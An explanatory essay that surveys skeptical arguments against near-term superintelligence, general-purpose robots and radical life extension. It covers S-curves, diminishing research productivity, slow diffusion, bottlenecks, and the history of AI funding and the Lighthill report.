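# Why Some Futurists and Critics Dismiss Radical Technological Change as a Near-Term Prospect

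## What is being dismissed, and by whom

Radical technological change is change large enough to alter the basic conditions of human life, such as who does the thinking and the work, or how long people live. Since the 1960s, a loose group of mathematicians, inventors and science-fiction writers has argued that such change is feasible and may be near. Here, "proponents" means everyone who makes this argument, whether they fear the change or look forward to it. Skeptics doubt that the technologies are feasible, that they are near, or that they would matter as much as proponents say.

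Most of the argument concerns three prospects. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It would probably come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. General-purpose robots would do the range of physical work that people do, including in kitchens and hospitals and on building sites, whereas the classic industrial robot repeats one job in one spot. Radical life extension means lengthening healthy human life by decades or more, beyond the longest lives on record.

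### The idea that joins them

Computer science, robotics and the biology of aging are separate fields. Proponents link them by arguing that a machine that could do research would speed up everything that depends on research, including the building of better machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1964) gave the idea of an "intelligence explosion" its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile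 enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought the explosion was unquestionable, but many skeptics doubt it, since each round of improvement might be harder than the one before. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

Thirty years later the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working because something smarter than people is driving events. He saw four routes to it: a single computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large computer network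 could do so, people could merge closely enough with their computers to count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. The first three depended mostly on steady improvements in hardware.

Vinge also stated what would prove him wrong, and few people on either side have done so as plainly. He reasoned that if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

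The inventor Ray Kurzweil widened the claim from minds to bodies. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, by which each generation of technology helps to build the next one faster. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade of the century brings twenty years' worth of progress at the pace of the year 2000, the second brings forty and the third eighty, and the ten decades add up to about 20,000 years' worth, the figure Kurzweil gives for the century. Half of that total falls in the last decade, so the figure depends on the doubling continuing for a full hundred years. Several forecasters disagree with him about whether such curves hold or flatten.

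On this basis, Kurzweil expected human-level AI by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity in 2045. He described three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He expected the first two to slow aging and then reverse it, with robots the size of blood cells repairing the body from inside, until people could live as long as they wanted. By "robotics" he mainly meant human-level AI. For robots in the ordinary sense, he pointed to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who described the machines of the 2040s as humanity's "evolutionary heirs".

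### Four kinds of dismissal

People wave these prospects away on four different grounds, and an answer to one of them leaves the others standing.

Some critics dismiss a technology as impossible. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue on mathematical grounds that AGI is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher. They argue, roughly, that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body, and that engineering an equal intelligence would require modeling that system. Since mathematics cannot fully model such systems, they conclude that nobody will ever succeed. When the first edition came out, Smith compared AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and the University at Buffalo's publicity, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), extended the claim of impossibility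 to any machine that would rival a crow.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*, argues that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that modelling the brain is impractical with present mathematics, and that a perfect model may be unnecessary anyway. The second objection seems more damaging, because Smith himself accepts that machine learning can outperform people where the rules are fixed, and it does so without a model of anyone's brain. The case for impossibility then depends on open-ended settings being different in kind, which is harder to prove than that brains are complicated.

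Others say that it is possible but far off. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a written debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, the novelist Ramez Naam says he is entirely convinced that smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle, whether people design them or copy human minds into computers. But he thinks the task is tremendously harder than enthusiasts suppose. He points out that most AI work at the time of the debate had nothing to do with building minds capable of general reasoning. He also does not expect a self-improving program to advance rapidly, because on many interesting problems exponential increases in computing power produce only steady progress.

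A third group expects the technology to arrive but change little. In 1962, B. V. Bowden told British television viewers that a machine as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that whoever could build the equal of a man could probably build something far better for twice the money. The economist Daron Acemoglu is the best-known recent member of this group. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports that he expects only modest economic effects from AI, partly because a system that learns from what people do will tend to reproduce it. He deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead, which is prudent, but his estimate therefore doesn't cover later effects.

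The last ground for dismissal is that the subject does not deserve the attention. Fisher and Severini give the example of Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI who is skeptical about the Singularity and also about forecasting so far ahead when there are nearer questions to address. She did give the Singularity the final chapter of a short introduction to AI, mostly to list the obstacles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a milder version of the argument in *The Singularity Is Far*. He finds "relatively little worth saying" about the Singularity in the present state of ignorance, but he does not claim to know that it is impossible, and he does not object to a few people devoting their lives to it.

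### Who the skeptics are

Proponents can't attribute Naam's skepticism to a dislike of the future. He would welcome much of what Kurzweil describes but expects it to arrive later. His novels are full of neural implants and uploaded brains. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) reproduces a passage in which he adds that he teaches at Singularity University, so people naturally assume he believes in the Singularity.

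Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, is even closer to the other camp. He sorted the major events of cosmic and human history into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil published as evidence of acceleration. Modis thinks the same history looks more like the middle of an S-curve, where growth seems exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The two men have used largely the same data to argue about this for years.

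Working researchers have other reasons for doubt. Fisher and Severini cite Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, who observed in 2007 that the vast majority of his colleagues in universities and industry were deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. Roboticists such as Rodney Brooks know how long a machine can take to go from a demonstration to routine use. Biologists of aging mainly doubt whether any treatment could extend human life well beyond the longest on record. A researcher in any of these fields may be skeptical about one prospect and hopeful about another.

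Humanist critics often decline to judge whether radical technological change is coming soon. Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's Singularity is an accurate picture of the future mistakes the nature of prophecy, and that the idea, like a science-fiction novel, is true to what its admirers think about human beings. This criticism would hold even if Kurzweil were right about every date, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether to prepare.

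Fisher and Severini divide the field into "transformationalists", who believe that continued AI development will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who do not. Each camp has a strong and a weak form, depending on how much its members think anyone can know about the distant future. Strong transformationalists, most clearly Kurzweil, consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, makes it conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible, both of which he considers likely but not certain. Weak skeptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts but reach a different conclusion. Strong skeptics such as Boden and Acemoglu decline to make such forecasts or doubt that there is a sound method for making them.

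The scheme is useful mainly because it separates how sure people are from which way they lean, but it fits some people imperfectly. Fisher and Severini class Vinge as a strong transformationalist, and in 1993 he did call the Singularity inevitable, given how people compete and what technology makes possible. Yet in the same paper he allowed that it might never happen. They also class the philosopher John Searle as a strong skeptic because he argued that computers could never have minds of the human kind. That is a confident claim about all future machines, which contrasts oddly with Boden's reluctance to make such claims.

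What divides the camps, in their view, is three questions that technical expertise cannot settle:

- Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and would people recognize one if they built it?
- Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will technological progress speed up, hold steady or stall?

They picture the third question as a race between bottlenecks and innovations. If bottlenecks multiply faster than new ideas can clear them, the result is stagnation. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next easier, and something like Kurzweil's world follows. A strong transformationalist must be certain of a favorable answer to each of the three questions.

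Fisher and Severini say that the answers cannot be scientifically proved. That seems right about the second question, which depends partly on what a forecast is for, but less convincing about the first. If intelligence means performance, as it does in the definitions of AGI and superintelligence above, then a machine that meets those definitions would settle the question, leaving only a dispute over whether to call its performance intelligent.

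### Feasibility, timing and the word "denial"

A feasibility claim is about whether people can build something at all, and a timing claim is about when. The debate between Dvorsky and Naam shows how easily two people can argue past each other when they don't separate the two. Dvorsky opens by saying that Naam seems to "draw the line" at superintelligent AI. Naam replies that he accepts it in principle but doubts that it is close. Dvorsky then imagines a world of runaway expert systems decades or centuries from now, and says that timelines don't really matter because the concern is feasibility. But Naam had conceded feasibility in his first answer. They still had to settle the timeline, how quickly such machines might improve themselves, and whether firewalls and filters could stop them.

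A prediction of when a technology will arrive can be wrong even if the technology is possible. The twentieth century ended without Good's ultraintelligent machine, which refutes his date but not his argument about machines designing machines. A skeptic who says "never" is more exposed than one who says "not for a century", since a single working example at any date would refute the first.

The word "Singularity" adds to the confusion. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* distinguishes several uses of it, from the upheaval of a single industry, as when digital photography displaced film, to machines replacing people as the most intelligent species on the planet. Naam dislikes the term because in mathematics it means a division by zero, and being twice as smart as a human does not let anyone become infinitely smart. Kurzweil agrees that growth rates stay finite, and says they only look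 vertical to the unenhanced people living through them. So a person can reject "the Singularity" and still accept much of what proponents mean by it.

Skepticism here means doubt backed by reasons that others can check, while dismissal means treating a prospect as not worth serious examination. Of the four grounds above, only the last is inherently dismissal. The other three are conclusions that people can reach with or without hard thought, and tone is a poor guide to how they reached them. In *Three arguments against the singularity*, the novelist Charles Stross summarizes his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist", which sounds dismissive, but he then tells readers to read Vinge, Moravec and Bostrom before continuing, and presents his arguments.

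Calling skepticism "denial" accuses the skeptic of having a motive rather than evidence. Dvorsky uses the word when he regrets that loose talk about the future has made "Singularity-denialism" fashionable, and early on he tells Naam that Naam is "denying" something that respected thinkers regard as a threat to human existence. Skeptics have two good reasons to object. First, the word is familiar from disputes about the Holocaust and climate change, where deniers reject established evidence, whereas a forecast about 2045 has no comparable evidence behind it yet. Second, using the word explains why someone holds a view before anyone has shown that the view is wrong.

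In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014), a proponent, replied to Naam's essay on why the Singularity is further off than it appears, but declined to say that Naam was wrong. He compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying several factors that nobody knows precisely. Two people can make honest guesses at those factors and reach very different estimates.

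## Reasons to expect slower change

Skeptics usually make one or more of four arguments. Growth that looks explosive tends to level off. Good ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. New tools take years or decades to spread through workplaces. And a process with many steps can go only as fast as its slowest steps.

Most of the skeptics below argue about timing, or about how much difference a technology would make once it arrived, and hardly any of their arguments concern feasibility. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), for example, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence and disputes only how fast they would improve from there.

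### Growth that levels off

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, objects to Kurzweil by arguing that all natural growth follows a logistic curve, the standard form of S-curve, and therefore that every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. His example is rabbits in a fenced field, which multiply faster as their numbers grow, then slow down as they run out of room.

Forecasters have trouble telling whether growth will continue or level off because the early part looks the same either way. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year at first looks like one that starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000.

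| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

In year 5 the gap is about 3%, smaller than the error in most measurements of technology, so nobody with only five years of data could tell the two apart. By year 15 one is more than thirty times the other. Modis thinks most people would call the difference unmistakable at a gap of 15%, which appears when growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling, soon after year 7 in this example.

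World population is the classic example of the risk in extrapolating accelerating growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to it and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

Modis also tried to estimate the ceilings. Kurzweil had written of the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth begins to look explosive. *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006) examined world population, American oil production and Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Modis judged that the knee came at 3% to 28% of the final ceiling, so growth after it could be at most about thirtyfold. He raised this limit to a hundredfold to be generous. Kurzweil expected computing power to eventually pass 10^50 operations per second, while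 Modis's rule capped it below 10^25.

This is the weakest step in his case. He calculated the ceiling from the knee of an exponential curve but, as he points out himself, such a curve has no knee. The position of the apparent bend depends on the graph's scale.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he argued that when one method reaches its limits, another takes over and growth continues. Computing went from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, and the speed a given sum could buy rose throughout. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to come next. In a reply to another critic, Jaron Lanier, he called the pattern a "cascade" of S-curves.

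Modis answers that the cascade has a limit too. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries, and together the bursts trace one large S-curve. But the number of stable elements was fixed, and nobody knows whether ways of computing are limited in the same way. Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepts that a trend can be extended only if methods to carry it further are available and will not saturate, so the two men disagree less on this point than they seem to. Engineers would have to determine whether a next method exists, because it can't be inferred from the shape of the past curve.

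Modis's own forecasts have a mixed record. In the 2012 chapter he wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling of 72% of the population. He expected the European Union to stay near 67% and the rest of the world to rise from 18% to 33% within ten years. The World Bank's *Internet users for the United States* puts the American figure at 94.7% in 2024. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) refers to the world population, and the United States and the European Union make up only about a tenth of it, so internet use in the rest of the world has also passed his 33% ceiling.

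He had allowed that growth in poorer countries would pick up again on a new S-curve after a lull of about a decade. But if a forecaster can add a new curve whenever growth exceeds the old curve's limit, the method is hard to tell apart from Kurzweil's cascade.

Modis did somewhat better at predicting historical milestones. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) extended the series of past milestones with both an exponential curve and an S-curve. The exponential curve predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the S-curve predicted none until 2033. By his count, none had occurred. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted. He now expects the next one around 2050. So far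 his S-curve has fit better than the exponential curve, but that depends on what he accepts as a milestone, and one of the four main lists of milestones behind the latest version of his curve came from ChatGPT.

The same dispute has now moved to AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures each model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that the model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR's original data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The uncertainty is large, partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

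In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve, or S-curve, to METR's time-horizon figures and put the midpoint of growth in June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the fit implied that the time horizon would level off at about twice its mid-2025 level. They did not offer this as a forecast, and they say the data alone cannot rule out either exponential or logistic growth.

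That forecast would have been poor. METR had measured time horizons of roughly one and a half to two and a quarter hours for the leading models of spring and summer 2025. By the turn of the year, a METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and predictions the researcher had made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

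A second model in the same paper is more useful because it amounts to a mathematical version of Kurzweil's cascade. Ge and colleagues treat a model's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the "reasoning" training that developers introduced in late 2024. They prove that multiplying several S-curves with staggered midpoints produces a curve that keeps climbing steeply until the last one levels off. Progress that looks exponential then depends on continued breakthroughs, which Kurzweil expects and Ge and colleagues consider uncertain. Their fit put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026. Progress showed no sign of slowing that autumn, when METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025.

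These arguments concern when a technology might arrive. They would count against its feasibility only if someone could show that progress will reach a limit below what the technology requires, and a trend that has not yet begun to level off gives almost no information about where that limit is.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress can also slow because each step takes more research effort than the one before. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the effective number of researchers. This effective number is research spending divided by the wages of highly skilled workers, so it counts money spent on equipment as well as people.

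The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, with no lasting slowdown. But the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold, so each unit of effort produced one eighteenth as much growth at the end of the period as at the start. For the American economy as a whole, the paper finds that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or by half about every thirteen years.

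The measure uses percentage improvements. A 35% improvement to a chip meant several hundred extra transistors in 1971 and hundreds of millions in 2014, so the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously. Bloom and colleagues have good reason to use percentages, since economic growth is also measured that way, and they find that steady exponential growth has required more and more researchers.

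Thorstad applies this to machines that improve themselves. He compares research to fishing in a pond without returning the catch, so that the easily fooled fish in the shallows are caught first. In the United States, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

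Thorstad thinks AI researchers would escape only a small part of the decline in research productivity, such as the part caused by people's difficulty in mastering an ever-larger body of knowledge. The rest occurs because the remaining ideas are harder to find, whoever is looking for them. Even a small decline in productivity would become large over many rounds of AI self-improvement.

He adds that computers' performance on tasks has grown far more slowly than their computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modeling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew by the same factor.

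Whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. In 2024 Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said that none had done so. METR's time horizon, published the next year, is the kind of measure he asked for, though it covers mainly software tasks and doesn't settle what intelligence is.

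Proponents' main reply accepts that ideas get harder to find. Human research slows down because the number of human researchers can't keep multiplying. If AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the argument using a standard model of economic growth. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labor. Then

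rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here the constant δ represents how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means researchers duplicate more of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the human workforce is fixed and β is above zero, A grows more slowly than exponentially, which is the skeptics' result.

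Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of computing power, C. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same machines, so L equals C × A, and the equation becomes

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, even though ideas are getting harder to find. If λ is 0.7, for example, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last when β is 0.5. When β is 0.9, each takes about 15% longer, so progress keeps slowing.

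So the argument depends on whether β is larger than λ. Bloom and colleagues show that β is above zero in every field they examined, but not that it exceeds λ for AI software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, derives conditions of this kind for networks of industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) has its own version of the condition but leaves measuring it to later work. METR attributes most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI's help with research, which shows that the feedback loop exists but not that it will sustain itself.

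In the comments on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, one reader pressed this objection. Another replied that diminishing returns were not meant to be decisive, but were one of five reasons for doubt that proponents had to overcome. That describes the paper fairly, since Thorstad gives an intelligence explosion a low prior probability from the start. This starting point also limits what the paper can show, because the claim he disputes is very strong. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. A reader could reject that claim entirely and still expect machines to overtake people within a decade or two.

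### From invention to use

The two arguments so far are about how fast researchers can improve a technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, focuses more on what happens after it improves. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

Some critics divide technological change into four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people and firms to use those products, and reorganizing work around them, which is slower. A laboratory can speed up the first stage a great deal without much effect on the last. Electric power is their main example. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. They gained much more once they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and changed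 the layout, training and management to suit. The benefits took nearly forty years from the first power stations to show up in productivity statistics.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move carefully. Rodney Brooks makes a similar argument about deploying robots.

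They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. A survey in August 2024 found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most of them used it rarely, and it assisted with only an estimated 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but trying a tool is still different from reorganizing work around it.

Their critics include the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027". In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the group argued that workers had started using chatbots without waiting for their employers' approval, even in cautious professions such as medicine and law. Anyone with a phone can use an AI model, whereas a factory worker in 1900 could not bring an electric motor to work. The group also expects the most important early use of AI to be AI research.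 An AI company can use a new model for that as soon as it is ready, even if hospitals are slow to adopt AI.

That second objection is more serious because even an accurate history of electricity may not apply to AI. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, far more capable models could appear while the rest of the economy is still adopting last year's.

The two sides have since narrowed their differences. Narayanan and Kapoor have stressed that a normal technology need not be trivial or predictable. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The thesis is therefore a forecast about AI short of strong AGI, combined with a judgment that strong AGI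 is not close. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 would reject that judgment but could accept nearly everything Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about electricity.

Employment data are a rough measure of how far AI has spread. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) similarly found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

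These results are roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect four years after ChatGPT's release. But proponents of a rapid takeoff would expect much the same, since most of them think the large effects will come from systems more capable than those employers have had time to adopt. Employment figures also don't capture changes in how people do the jobs they keep. The evidence counts against the prediction that the chatbots of 2023 would replace most office workers by 2026, but it is little help in predicting what will happen by 2030.

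Slow diffusion delays AI's consequences and, for some years, makes them smaller, but it has no bearing on whether or when anyone can build a superintelligence.

### Steps that cannot be hurried

If nine-tenths of a job can be done instantly but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets done only ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who applied it to growth. Production has many such weak links, and as machines get better at everything else, the weak links increasingly determine the overall pace.

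In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2024) estimates that AI will raise productivity only slightly over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving on that work. He takes about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27% on labor, or about 14.4% of total costs once he includes equipment. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade. He lowers this to about 0.5% because the experiments covered tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

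Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound, but his result depends almost entirely on the inputs. If AI made the affected tasks free, productivity would rise by only about 5% if those tasks were 4.6% of the economy, but tenfold if they were 90%. Acemoglu drew his shares from studies of what AI could do around 2023, and he left out any effect of AI on scientific research. His estimate is reasonable for what tools of that generation could do in a decade. Proponents who expect machines to do nearly all tasks, including research, disagree with him about the inputs.

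In AI research itself, the weak links may be computing power, energy, data or the time that experiments take. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the dangers of AI seriously, adds human decisions to the list and warns that a feedback loop alone doesn't determine how fast growth will be. Ord focuses on how long each cycle of the loop takes, from one AI system to the better system it helps to build. If each cycle takes a year, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the improvement in each cycle. For growth to approach a vertical line, the cycles must shrink rapidly toward zero, and he thinks they would probably reach a point where they could get no shorter.

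Ord shows that standard models overlook processes that grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. His argument makes a mathematical singularity somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it still allows for a very rapid rise before the cycle time reaches its minimum.

Some readers of Harris's summary object that bottlenecks are rarely absolute. A laboratory short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that learn from less. This objection works well for software, where one input can often replace another, but less well for chip factories and power stations, which take years to build and need permits. One reader adds that Thorstad's argument would also imply that machines could not have surpassed people at chess and Go.

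Biology is harder still. An AI system might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but researchers have to wait for patients in a trial to get better or worse, and regulators want to see the results before approving the drug. Researchers can get an early indication from animals or from blood markers that seem to track aging. But to test directly whether a treatment lets people live well beyond the longest lifespan on record, they have to wait for people to live that long.

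## Reputation, funding and status as motives

Many proponents suggest that scientists first became skeptical because of their field's dealings with funders rather than because of arguments about S-curves and bottlenecks. In their account, researchers in a young field make bold promises that fail, and funders cut the field's budget. The researchers who remain disown the long-range claims, partly to win back trust, and turn to smaller problems that they can finish. Students, even those who never saw the promises fail, then notice that people lose jobs and respect for talking about the original goal, so they avoid the subject too. By that stage, outsiders can learn little from the field's silence about whether the goal is feasible.

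Failed promises are also evidence, which complicates proponents' claim that skeptics are protecting their status. A researcher who has seen three predictions of thinking machines fail has good reason to discount the fourth, even if nobody's budget is at stake. To show that status influences these doubts, proponents need evidence that skeptics doubt more than this experience warrants, or that they express doubts in public that they don't hold in private.

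### Artificial intelligence

In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing predicted that anyone trying to build intelligent machines would meet great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought they were probably wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In a 1948 report, he had written that intellectuals had more to lose than other people from a rival in intellectual power.

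The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, Turing's best-known opponent, fits this description only partly. In 1949 he argued that no machine could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. He also warned that the idea of thinking like machines lent itself to harmful political dogmas and eroded religious belief. He clearly cared about more than the technical question, but as a neurosurgeon he had little reason at the time to fear for his job.

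The founders of AI made many promises that could fail. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of taking over every human function in an organization. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, and points out that early AI had few commercial uses and depended on a handful of government sponsors. Researchers therefore had to persuade those sponsors that a spectacular success was close.

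Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, commissioned the most famous review of AI from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who had never worked in the field. The council published his review with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or recognize speech. Category C used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted mainly of building robots, by which he meant machines that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job. He found respectable if disappointing results in A and C, but B had gone so badly that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

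Lighthill relied heavily on the field's record. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with little useful result. Programs that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possible combinations exploded. Respected scientists were still writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Both dates passed without such machines. Lighthill thought it wise to compare such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out. But he also considered the machine reading of handwriting completely out of reach, and by 1996 commercial check readers could recognize handwritten digits.

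Funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly dried up, according to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025). Historians have complicated the apparent explanation that funders were punishing the field for broken promises. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, although his report was supposed to be independent. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, which counted against category B from the start.

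Haigh goes further, saying that the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. Michie's department wanted an expensive American computer, and its members had quarreled over administrative work and access to equipment. In 1982 Lighthill wrote that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". The laboratory was therefore punished at least partly for being costly and difficult to manage.

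Lighthill also speculated about the other side's motives. He mentioned a theory that men do creative work to make up for being unable to bear children, and tentatively described the robot builders' attitude to their robots as "pseudo-maternal". His evidence was that the robots played games and stacked toy bricks, but he admitted that the hypothesis was highly uncertain.

AI as a whole grew fast despite the cuts. Haigh found that membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. American military funding did become harder to get, largely because Congress had barred the Pentagon's research agency from paying for work without a direct military use. Congress was worried during the Vietnam era about the military's power over universities. The elite laboratories suffered most, and their members later wrote many of the memoirs.

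The slump after the 1980s boom fits the alleged mechanism better. Companies had invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and investors pulled out when sales fell. *Between the Booms*, Haigh's article in Communications of the ACM, describes how grants became harder to get and attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, then fell until about 1999. Some corporate groups carried on under other names, and rule-based programs returned in the 1990s as "business logic". Rodney Brooks said that nobody talked about replicating the full range of human intelligence any more, and that researchers had retreated into specialized subproblems.

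Researchers worried about their reputations would be expected to drop an embarrassing label. Their retreat into subproblems is harder to interpret, because it produced results. In those years, researchers made speech recognition usable by training statistical models on large amounts of text, and a few groups outside the old centers of AI revived neural networks, the basis of most of today's AI. Researchers may have chosen narrower problems simply because they could solve them.

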